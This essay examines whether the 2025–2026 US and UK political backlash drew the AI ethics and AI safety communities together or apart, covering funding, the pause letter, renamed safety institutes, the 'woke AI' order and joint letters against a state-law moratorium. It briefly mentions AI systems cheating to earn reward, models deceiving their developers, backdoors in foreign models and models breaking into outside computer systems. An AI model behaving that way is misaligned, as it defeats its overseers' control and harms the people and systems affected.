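# Whether the political backlash of 2025 drew the AI ethics and AI safety communities together or apart

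## The two communities and their quarrel before 2025

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. People in AI safety study how advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and how to prevent that. Both want governments to regulate AI companies, but since about 2016 they have quarrelled over which dangers deserve attention first.

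From January 2025, US officials and their allies attacked both communities, calling ethics work censorious and safety work an obstacle to winning the AI race. A common opponent can lead rivals to cooperate or to blame each other, or tempt one of them to settle with the opponent on its own. Judging which of these happened requires knowing how the two communities related to each other beforehand. By the end of 2024, they were already both quarrelling and signing letters together.

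### What each community studies, and who pays

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two communities to different intellectual sources. Safety research began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that people could not control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. A later research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this fear into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Ethics research grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If a hiring program turns away qualified women, a safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will look at the history recorded in the data and ask who chose the objective and whom it serves.

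The ethics community's main conference is FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. AIES, on AI, ethics and society, is more mixed and has also published papers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. The community's best-known organisations include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of data and automation. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased systems, especially face recognition. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after losing her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020, in a dispute over a paper on language models. Gebru says Google fired her, but TIME reports that Google says she resigned.

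Safety researchers publish at the large general machine learning conferences. Among advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, "particularly existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence", according to its note in Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation presses for AI policy in Washington. Encode is harder to place. As Encode Justice, it was a youth movement that campaigned on algorithmic bias as well as catastrophic risks. More recently its co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, praised an Illinois statute as "the strongest AI safety law in the country", in remarks that Encode AI reproduces. A coalition between Encode and a safety group is therefore weaker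 evidence of a truce than one between AI Now and a safety group.

Much of the safety community's money has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where a donation or a career does the most good. Its early favourites included mosquito nets to prevent malaria, but many members later turned to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do now. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) sets out the reasoning. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Even a small chance of extinction then outweighs most present problems. If there could be a trillion future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in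 expectation. People who expect dangerous AI soon can worry about it without accepting longtermism, but longtermism shaped who gave money and what they funded.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had directed $260 million to work on risks from advanced AI by October 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Another large funder, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, collapsed the next month. The Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The ethics groups have relied more on general-purpose foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur.

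### The distraction argument

Ethics researchers have long argued that talk of future catastrophe takes attention and money away from the harms AI is causing now. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, made this case in 2016, about six years before ChatGPT was released, in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings about superhuman machines had attracted millions of dollars, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination in software already used to make decisions about people at work and in court. Later that year, Crawford and Calo (2016) made the same argument to scientists in *Nature*.

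The argument holds only if attention, money and talent are scarce and catastrophe takes a share that would otherwise have gone to present harms. The second condition is doubtful. Baum points out that for someone who reasons about the far future, AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, so a donor who gave up on AI might well turn to those rather than to biased sentencing software. Lawmakers and newspapers may behave differently from donors, and researchers have since run experiments on the public.

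Another version of the charge avoids this difficulty because it concerns motive, and a company can gain from postponing accountability even if nobody's grant shrinks. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now said that industry figures who dwell on hypothetical superhuman systems "position accountability right out into the future".

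Gebru's objection to effective altruism went further. In a 2022 essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she held the movement's donors partly responsible for the harms, because money meant for safety had helped build the dangerous technology. Wealthy backers had founded OpenAI to build "beneficial" general AI, OpenAI's GPT-3 had set off a race to build larger language models, and most of the $704 million that Anthropic, another safety-minded company, raised in 2021 came from effective altruist billionaires. The funding history gives her complaint some support, though the complaint applies more to the companies and their investors than to safety researchers who want the companies stopped. Some critics inside the field also disliked the concentration of money. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review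 that a few key funders selected, knowingly or not, for ideas they already liked.

The safety community's complaint was quieter, and was mostly that the ethics community's problems were less important. Baum says openly that racial bias in criminal justice may have little effect on humanity's long-run course, so a strict long-term ethic gives it low priority. He notes the irony that this ethic rests on the equal worth of every life, which is also the principle behind opposition to racism. Roytburg and Miller record a more practical grievance, that engineers find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" hard to translate into changes to a model. Neither view is hostile, but people who worked on wrongful arrests understandably disliked hearing that their subject was a low priority.

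### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel reached a wide audience in late March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

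The pause letter's first supporting reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others about the harms of ever larger language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but condemned nearly everything else in it. They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" and objected that the institute had ignored exploited workers, the taking of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Instead of a pause, they asked for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' outputs. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts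 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The two groups differed less in their demands than in their tone. Both wanted binding regulation and companies held responsible for harm, and neither wanted "unelected tech leaders" to decide. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they claimed that the institute addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it did ask about propaganda and lost jobs. But it treated these as future problems, and it didn't mention discrimination or the people who filter models' outputs. The dispute was about who was speaking, who was funding them, and whether phrases like "powerful digital minds" warn people about a product or advertise it. Roytburg and Miller list support for the moratorium as a point of convergence between the communities, which is hard to reconcile with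 the reply from Gebru and colleagues.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their signatures were unlikely to reassure critics who already thought the subject was convenient for companies. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the label "TESCREAL" for a bundle of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They tied the bundle to eugenics in a paper that DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questioned whether the label explains anything about the people it covers.

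### Cooperation before the backlash

Scholars tried early on to reconcile the two communities. Baum suggested that people who care about AI's effects on society, now or later, should unite against those who build it only for its intellectual interest. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of concerns a mistake. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argued that the labels misdescribed what researchers disagreed about.

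*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) contained the most practical plan. Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a measure without having to agree on the reasons for it. One group might support mandatory audits to catch discrimination, while another supported the same audits to catch signs of lost control. Stix and Maas also warned that a shift in the political mood could make progress much harder, and that policymakers might come to treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. Several of these authors worked at institutes that study catastrophic or existential risk, so the scholarly overtures came largely from the safety side.

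Practical steps toward cooperation followed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed AI Now's ideas on legal liability and on regulating general-purpose models throughout their development. In October, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, asked Congress in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* to reject "the false choice" between present and future harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, two core ethics groups, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed a statement with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a safety-minded think tank on extreme risks. The statement, included in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, put existing harms first, but the groups still signed it together more than a year before the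 backlash.

Both tendencies appeared within five weeks the following spring. On 18 March 2024 Data & Society and 20 other groups, none of them AI safety groups, wrote to the US commerce secretary about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), they described the evidence on existential risk as "in many ways speculative". A footnote repeated a congressional committee's complaint that such research was "often self-referential". Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) presented the letter as a response to the attention some in industry and government gave to existential risks.

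On 23 April the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and three partners asked Congress for $47.7 million more for NIST's research account. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) counted more than 90 signatories. The list published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as seven of the 21 groups from the March letter, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In November, after the presidential election, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined ten other groups in urging Congress to pass AI bills that its committees had already approved.

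| Date | Subject | AI safety groups | Leading AI ethics groups | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Federal licensing of AI | Future of Life Institute, Encode Justice | None | None |
| November 2023 | Regulation, at the UK summit | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AI Now, Algorithmic Justice League | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy & Technology |
| March 2024 | NIST and present harms | None | Data & Society, AI Now | ACLU, unions, consumer groups |
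| April 2024 | Money for NIST | Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute, Encode Justice | None | ACLU, Public Citizen, technology companies |
| November 2024 | Passing pending AI bills | Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode Justice | None | Open Markets Institute, a Catholic social justice lobby |

Civil liberties and consumer groups were already signing letters with safety groups in 2024, usually on modest requests such as an agency's budget. AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League mostly were not. A 2025 letter signed by both AI Now and the Future of Life Institute would therefore be more significant than one signed by the ACLU and the Center for AI Safety, which would continue an existing practice.

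### What would count as together or apart

Some signs of coming together take more effort than others. A sign-on letter, which one or a few groups draft and others then sign, can take an afternoon, and its signatories need never speak. Working for a law the other community wants takes more effort, because it uses staff time and political capital on somebody else's priority. A shared funder is an ambiguous sign, since one foundation can fund two groups that ignore each other. Co-authorship requires the most from individuals, because people who write a paper together have to engage with each other's questions. Roytburg and Miller prefer it to citations as a measure for that reason.

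Signs of separation would include public blame, for instance if ethics researchers held safety advocates responsible for the government's turn against regulation, and rival programmes that leave out the other community's concerns. Another sign would be one community gaining money or official access while the government shut the other out, which can happen without any ill will between them. These signs can coexist with cooperation. For example, two groups may defend the same state law while competing for the same foundation's money.

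Even a clear change after January 2025 would not show that the backlash caused it. In the same months, Congress took up a proposal to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, which groups that supported those laws would have fought even if the government had never attacked them. AI systems also became much more capable and far more widely used, which made loss of control seem less remote and present harms more common. Stronger evidence would be an organisation that had refused to sign joint letters before 2025, signed them afterwards and gave the attacks as its reason. Research is the hardest to link to the backlash, because a paper that appears in mid-2025 may come out of a collaboration that began in 2023.

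## Official documents: how governments treated safety and fairness

US officials attacked both communities in the first months of 2025. Safety work later returned to government under the name of security or standards, but fairness work did not, and officials began to use "bias" to mean nearly the opposite of what fairness researchers meant by it.

### Vance's speech in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then made three complaints, each with a different target.

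Vance's best-known criticism was that worrying about safety wastes time. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, arguing that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. Kate Crawford had also used the word "hand-wringing" in 2016. Vance's remark fits the AI safety community best, but he never mentioned loss of control or extinction, and the laws he criticised by name were European rules on privacy and online content.

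Vance also accused large companies, rather than researchers, of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. When a "massive incumbent" asks for such rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Sarah Myers West of AI Now had also voiced suspicion of industry motives, but she wanted stricter rules for those companies, while Vance wanted fewer.

Vance's remaining complaint was that "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". His examples were image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would be free from "ideological bias" and would never restrict free speech, and he objected to European rules against "so-called misinformation".

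Vance objected to how much emphasis safety received. Towards the end, in a passage that RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reproduces, he added that none of this meant "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters". He had also promised to stop hostile states from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", a goal many safety researchers share. He made no similar concession about bias. In his account, the people who had tried to make image generators more diverse had no legitimate aim.

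Some of Vance's supporters nevertheless heard his speech as a single attack on both safety and fairness campaigners. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech for rejecting earlier summits, where interest groups had sought to slow or even pause AI development. It then criticised the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which had warned of biased algorithms, as "fundamentally fear-based". R Street treated campaigners for a pause and campaigners against discrimination alike as pessimists to whom the United States had stopped listening. That is a fair reading of the speech taken alone.

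### A new meaning for "bias"

Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI and signed a replacement before Vance spoke. Biometric Update describes the replacement, signed in January, as an attempt to eliminate "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" from AI development, neither of which concerns the risk of losing control of AI.

In early March 2025, NIST, the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent a revised research agreement to scientists who worked with the institute through a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a news report, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and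 economic competitiveness". NIST also removed from the agreement the development of tools for tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content, which help people recognise deepfakes.

"Safety" and "fairness" lost their place in official documents together, but only fairness faced a competing goal that also used the word "bias", the removal of ideological bias. To a fairness researcher, a system is biased when it treats one group worse than another without good reason. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* gives the example of hiring systems that penalised résumés containing the word "women". A developer might fix such a system by changing its training data or adjusting its scores. Someone looking for ideological bias can object to that fix because it alters the system's output to serve a social goal. Two people could therefore both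 promise to "reduce bias" in the same hiring system and make opposite changes to it.

A list of desired skills is only weak evidence about research. The government changed the kind of help it wanted from its partners, but the agreement did not forbid the study of discriminatory hiring software, and a university could continue that work without a request from NIST.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

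Britain had moved first. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Most important to the ethics community, it also stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

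When Britain opened the institute in 2023, the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. The 2025 announcement said the institute would leave aside "bias" and "freedom of speech", with the latter phrase replacing "misinformation". Fortune (2025) interpreted the new phrase as a reference to AI-fuelled disinformation. If that is right, the British government had adopted Vance's framing, in which the danger comes from those who police false claims rather than from the claims themselves.

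It is harder to tell how much fairness work the institute gave up. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start". Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much on bias, in which case fairness researchers lost work they had been promised rather than an existing programme.

When Britain renamed its AI institute, safety researchers lost very little apart from the name. Kyle (2025) explained the change to the chair of the House of Commons science committee by listing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement of the same day, 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025), cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks would come not only from malicious users but "from the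 models themselves". Risk from the models is the safety community's central worry, and the minister called the renamed institute "critical" to dealing with it.

In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security". The duties he gave CAISI were largely national security work. It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities, and examine foreign systems for backdoors. It would also argue abroad against "burdensome" regulation of American technology.

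Lutnick's statement does not mention bias, fairness, discrimination or loss of control. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. This list gave researchers studying whether American models might deceive their own developers less to hope for than the British statement gave their colleagues in London. The word "demonstrable" also recalls the 2024 letter in which Data & Society and its partners had questioned the evidence on existential risk. The ethics groups had wanted the government to turn from speculative risks to discrimination, but Lutnick focused on weapons and hacking instead.

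### The Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan also called for investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and in methods for controlling AI systems, both long-standing subjects of safety research. It justified this investment on the practical grounds that the armed forces can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. CAISI would also test frontier models for national security risks. As the German Marshall Fund notes, NIST would develop guidelines on deepfakes, a subject close to the one it had dropped from its agreement in March.

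On the same day, Trump signed an order on bias in the new sense. Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", and "existential" is a word the safety community uses. The order cites a handful of incidents as evidence. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope and of Vikings in pictures, and another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. These were real defects, and a fairness researcher could object to the second without changing any principles.

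The order's definition of DEI is much broader than its examples. Alongside the distortion of facts about race or sex, it lists systemic racism, unconscious bias, critical race theory, intersectionality and "transgenderism", as well as discrimination by race or sex. Trump condemned discrimination in the same sentence as several of the ideas researchers use to explain how it happens. In their work on face recognition, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru looked at race and sex together because the software failed most often on darker-skinned women. This approach is usually called "intersectionality".

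In practice, the order restricts which large language models federal agencies can buy. A model must meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", it must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply with the second principle by disclosing, among other things, the standing instructions it gives the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke the rules and didn't fix the violation, the company pays for shutting the system down.

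The limits of Trump's order matter when judging how far the government attacked fairness work. The order says Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers, and its main rules cover language models, not the scoring software that banks and employers use. A bank could still test its lending software for discrimination. The order also told officials to make exceptions to its neutrality rule for national security systems where appropriate. This was the only area where Trump allowed exceptions, and safety work had moved there.

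Some safeguards for ordinary people also survived, described in neutral terms. Two memos from the White House budget office require agencies to provide human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI". The German Marshall Fund finds their language close to that of the Biden administration. These rules can help someone who loses benefits because of a faulty program, whatever caused the fault. Ethics researchers could therefore still get part of what they wanted from the federal government after July 2025, if it was not presented as fairness.

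### Frontier risk and state discrimination laws in 2026

At the end of May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium. In a short announcement reported by The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", namely AI innovation and adoption. FedScoop reported that the consortium had about 280 members, up from about 200 at the start, and that it had never been clear what the group was doing.

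Days later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems and gets priority access to them. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners wrote to Trump asking him to release it. In a single week, officials had removed the word "safety" from the name of a little-used research group and begun a far more consequential programme for examining the most capable models. Name changes alone were therefore a poor guide to whether safety was still losing ground.

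The same June documents suggest that officials saw no conflict between examining frontier models for danger and opposing equity measures. To introduce the security order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists Trump's earlier achievements in AI, including the order against models with "ideological biases or social agendas" and a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

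On 29 September 2026 the heads of the large AI companies came to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu notes leaves room for a tougher federal regime.

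Both communities had demanded outside audits for years, so the accord gave safety advocates something they had asked for, but on the companies' terms. Vance also spoke at the launch, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes him as preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. In Paris he had warned against safety rules that suit incumbents, but nineteen months later he was promoting a safety agreement whose private signatories were six of the biggest AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed but called it only "a start".

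The December 2025 order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. One ground for a challenge, quoted by the German Marshall Fund, is that a law may "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". This applies the argument of the "woke AI" order to the states. According to that argument, if a model's raw output is true, a law requiring a company to correct it for unequal effects requires the company to falsify it. The December order uses a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. The argument is weak for many of the decisions such laws cover. A program that ranks job applicants makes predictions that may be wrong more often for one group than for another, so correcting them can make them more accurate.

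The administration kept to this course through 2026. In June it presented the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". It also proposed a national framework that, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws, protect free speech and create no new regulators. The proposal was not law when AGORA collected it in July. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. The German Marshall Fund notes that the Constitution gives only Congress that power, which is why many lawyers expect the December order to face challenges. Still, the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage a state legislature from passing a law.

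Safety advocates also had reason to fear the order. It also targets state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Trump exempted child safety laws from the order but offered no general exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. The two communities therefore faced something much closer to a common attack in the states than in Washington. The same had been true earlier in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

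### Was safety cut too, and only later restored?

This may have been less planned than it looks. Early in 2025 the US government seemed ready to abolish official safety work. Axios (2025) reported on 20 February that the administration was targeting the AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, a group that included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. The staff had not been invited to the Paris summit. Fortune noted that the firings seemed at odds with Lutnick's confirmation hearing, where he had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI. Both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" were then deleted from the March agreement. Up to that point, the government's actions looked like a single attack on both communities.

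| Date | What officials did | Effect on safety work | Effect on fairness work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | US targeted safety institute's staff for firing | Threatened | No separate measure |
| February 2025 | UK renamed its institute | Kept as security work | Put outside the institute's focus |
| March 2025 | NIST revised its partner agreement | Term deleted | Term deleted, "ideological bias" added |
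| June 2025 | US renamed its institute | Kept for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not mentioned |
| July 2025 | Action Plan and "woke AI" order | Research and testing added | DEI removed from guidance and purchases |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Disclosure laws at risk | Discrimination laws at risk |
| June 2026 | Order on frontier AI and security | Government review of frontier systems | "Woke AI" order listed as an achievement |
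| September 2026 | White House Accord | Audits and internal controls | No reported provision |

The objection is right about the United States up to June 2025 but wrong about Britain, where the government separated safety from fairness in its first announcement. It also explains only the timing. Safety work was under threat for about four months and then regained an institute, a research agenda and eventually the president's attention. As of early December 2026, none of these documents contained anything comparable for fairness researchers.

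The recovery does not show that officials had come to like safety advocates. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", and calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" in the same article. By then models had broken into outside computer systems, which a government concerned with national security could hardly ignore. Discrimination by a hiring program does not alarm a defence ministry in the same way, however many people it affects. The two communities therefore fared differently partly because they study different kinds of harm, and a smaller gap would probably have opened between them under a less hostile administration too.

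The German Marshall Fund advised Europeans who still wanted to be heard in Washington to stop presenting their proposals as AI safety and to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead. A safety researcher could follow that advice by changing a few words in a funding application, but a fairness researcher would have had to propose work on a different subject, because the list did not include discrimination.

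Official texts can show that the government made this offer to one community and not the other, but not how either community took it. The first responses to the renamings don't settle that question. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American change on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". The AI Now Institute criticised the British change as a turn towards defence, partly on security grounds, warning that weaknesses in frontier models threaten national security. A safety group content with CAISI's new name might still fight for Colorado's discrimination law, or it might leave that fight to others.

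## Joint letters against blocking state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Both communities opposed this moratorium. Hundreds of organisations signed letters against it and against an attempt to revive it that autumn. Some were ethics groups that had rarely signed anything alongside safety groups.

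### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill that Donald Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined which laws it would block. "AI models" included the frontier systems that worry the safety community. An automated decision system was any process that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that influences or replaces a human decision. That definition covers programs that rank job applicants, so the moratorium would also have blocked laws that the ethics community cares about.

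The ethics community had more to lose immediately, because safety groups that fought the moratorium in May were mostly defending laws they hoped to pass. Illinois had passed a law in 2024 forbidding employers to use AI that discriminates against protected groups, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for membership in such a group. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void that law. The only frontier AI measures he could cite were California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill.

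The bill spared general laws that also apply to AI, so in principle a state could still have enforced its ordinary ban on discrimination at work. But a regulator who suspects hiring software of discriminating has to find out how it treats different applicants. Opponents argued that without state rules on transparency, regulators often couldn't see enough of a system to enforce even the general laws.

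The House passed the budget bill, including the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, therefore tied the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband. This drew new opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that advocacy groups warned states they could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme if they regulated AI, not just of the $500 million in new money.

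On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1, with Cruz in the majority, for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban.

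The margin of the vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) explains that the one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle. Mowshowitz also accepts another commentator's account that senators arranged a near-unanimous vote to save face once the moratorium had clearly lost. The result shows that the moratorium's supporters no longer had a majority, but it doesn't show how many senators cared about discrimination or catastrophe.

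### Three letters in six weeks

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent the first large joint letter to the House on 19 May, with more than 140 signatories. The letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), is mostly about present harms: biased decisions in health care, sexual conversations between chatbots and children, and deepfake pornography. It also warns of "large-scale threats", such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons, but does not mention loss of control.

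Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Data & Society and DAIR all signed Demand Progress's letter. The last two were surprising signatories, because Data & Society had questioned the evidence on existential risk in 2024 and DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, had condemned the pause letter in 2023. Neither group had to accept any claim about existential risk to sign, since Demand Progress had written about weapons and hacking instead.

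On 12 June senators received the second letter, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which brings together over 240 national rights organisations. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban* was mainly about algorithmic discrimination, though it also covered scams, consumer privacy and AI in political advertising. The Leadership Conference warned that the moratorium could stop enforcement of laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require testing or accuracy standards for face recognition. Six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by face recognition software were Black. The letter's other examples included software that had wrongly advised landlords to turn away Black and Latino renters, and systems that had cut disabled people off from public benefits.

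No AI safety group signed the letter, but neither did the AI ethics groups AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* described the signatories as civil rights organisations, and most of them were, though some were unions or digital rights groups. The Leadership Conference seems to have gathered its usual allies rather than deliberately excluded safety groups. It had also signed the May letter, alongside two safety groups.

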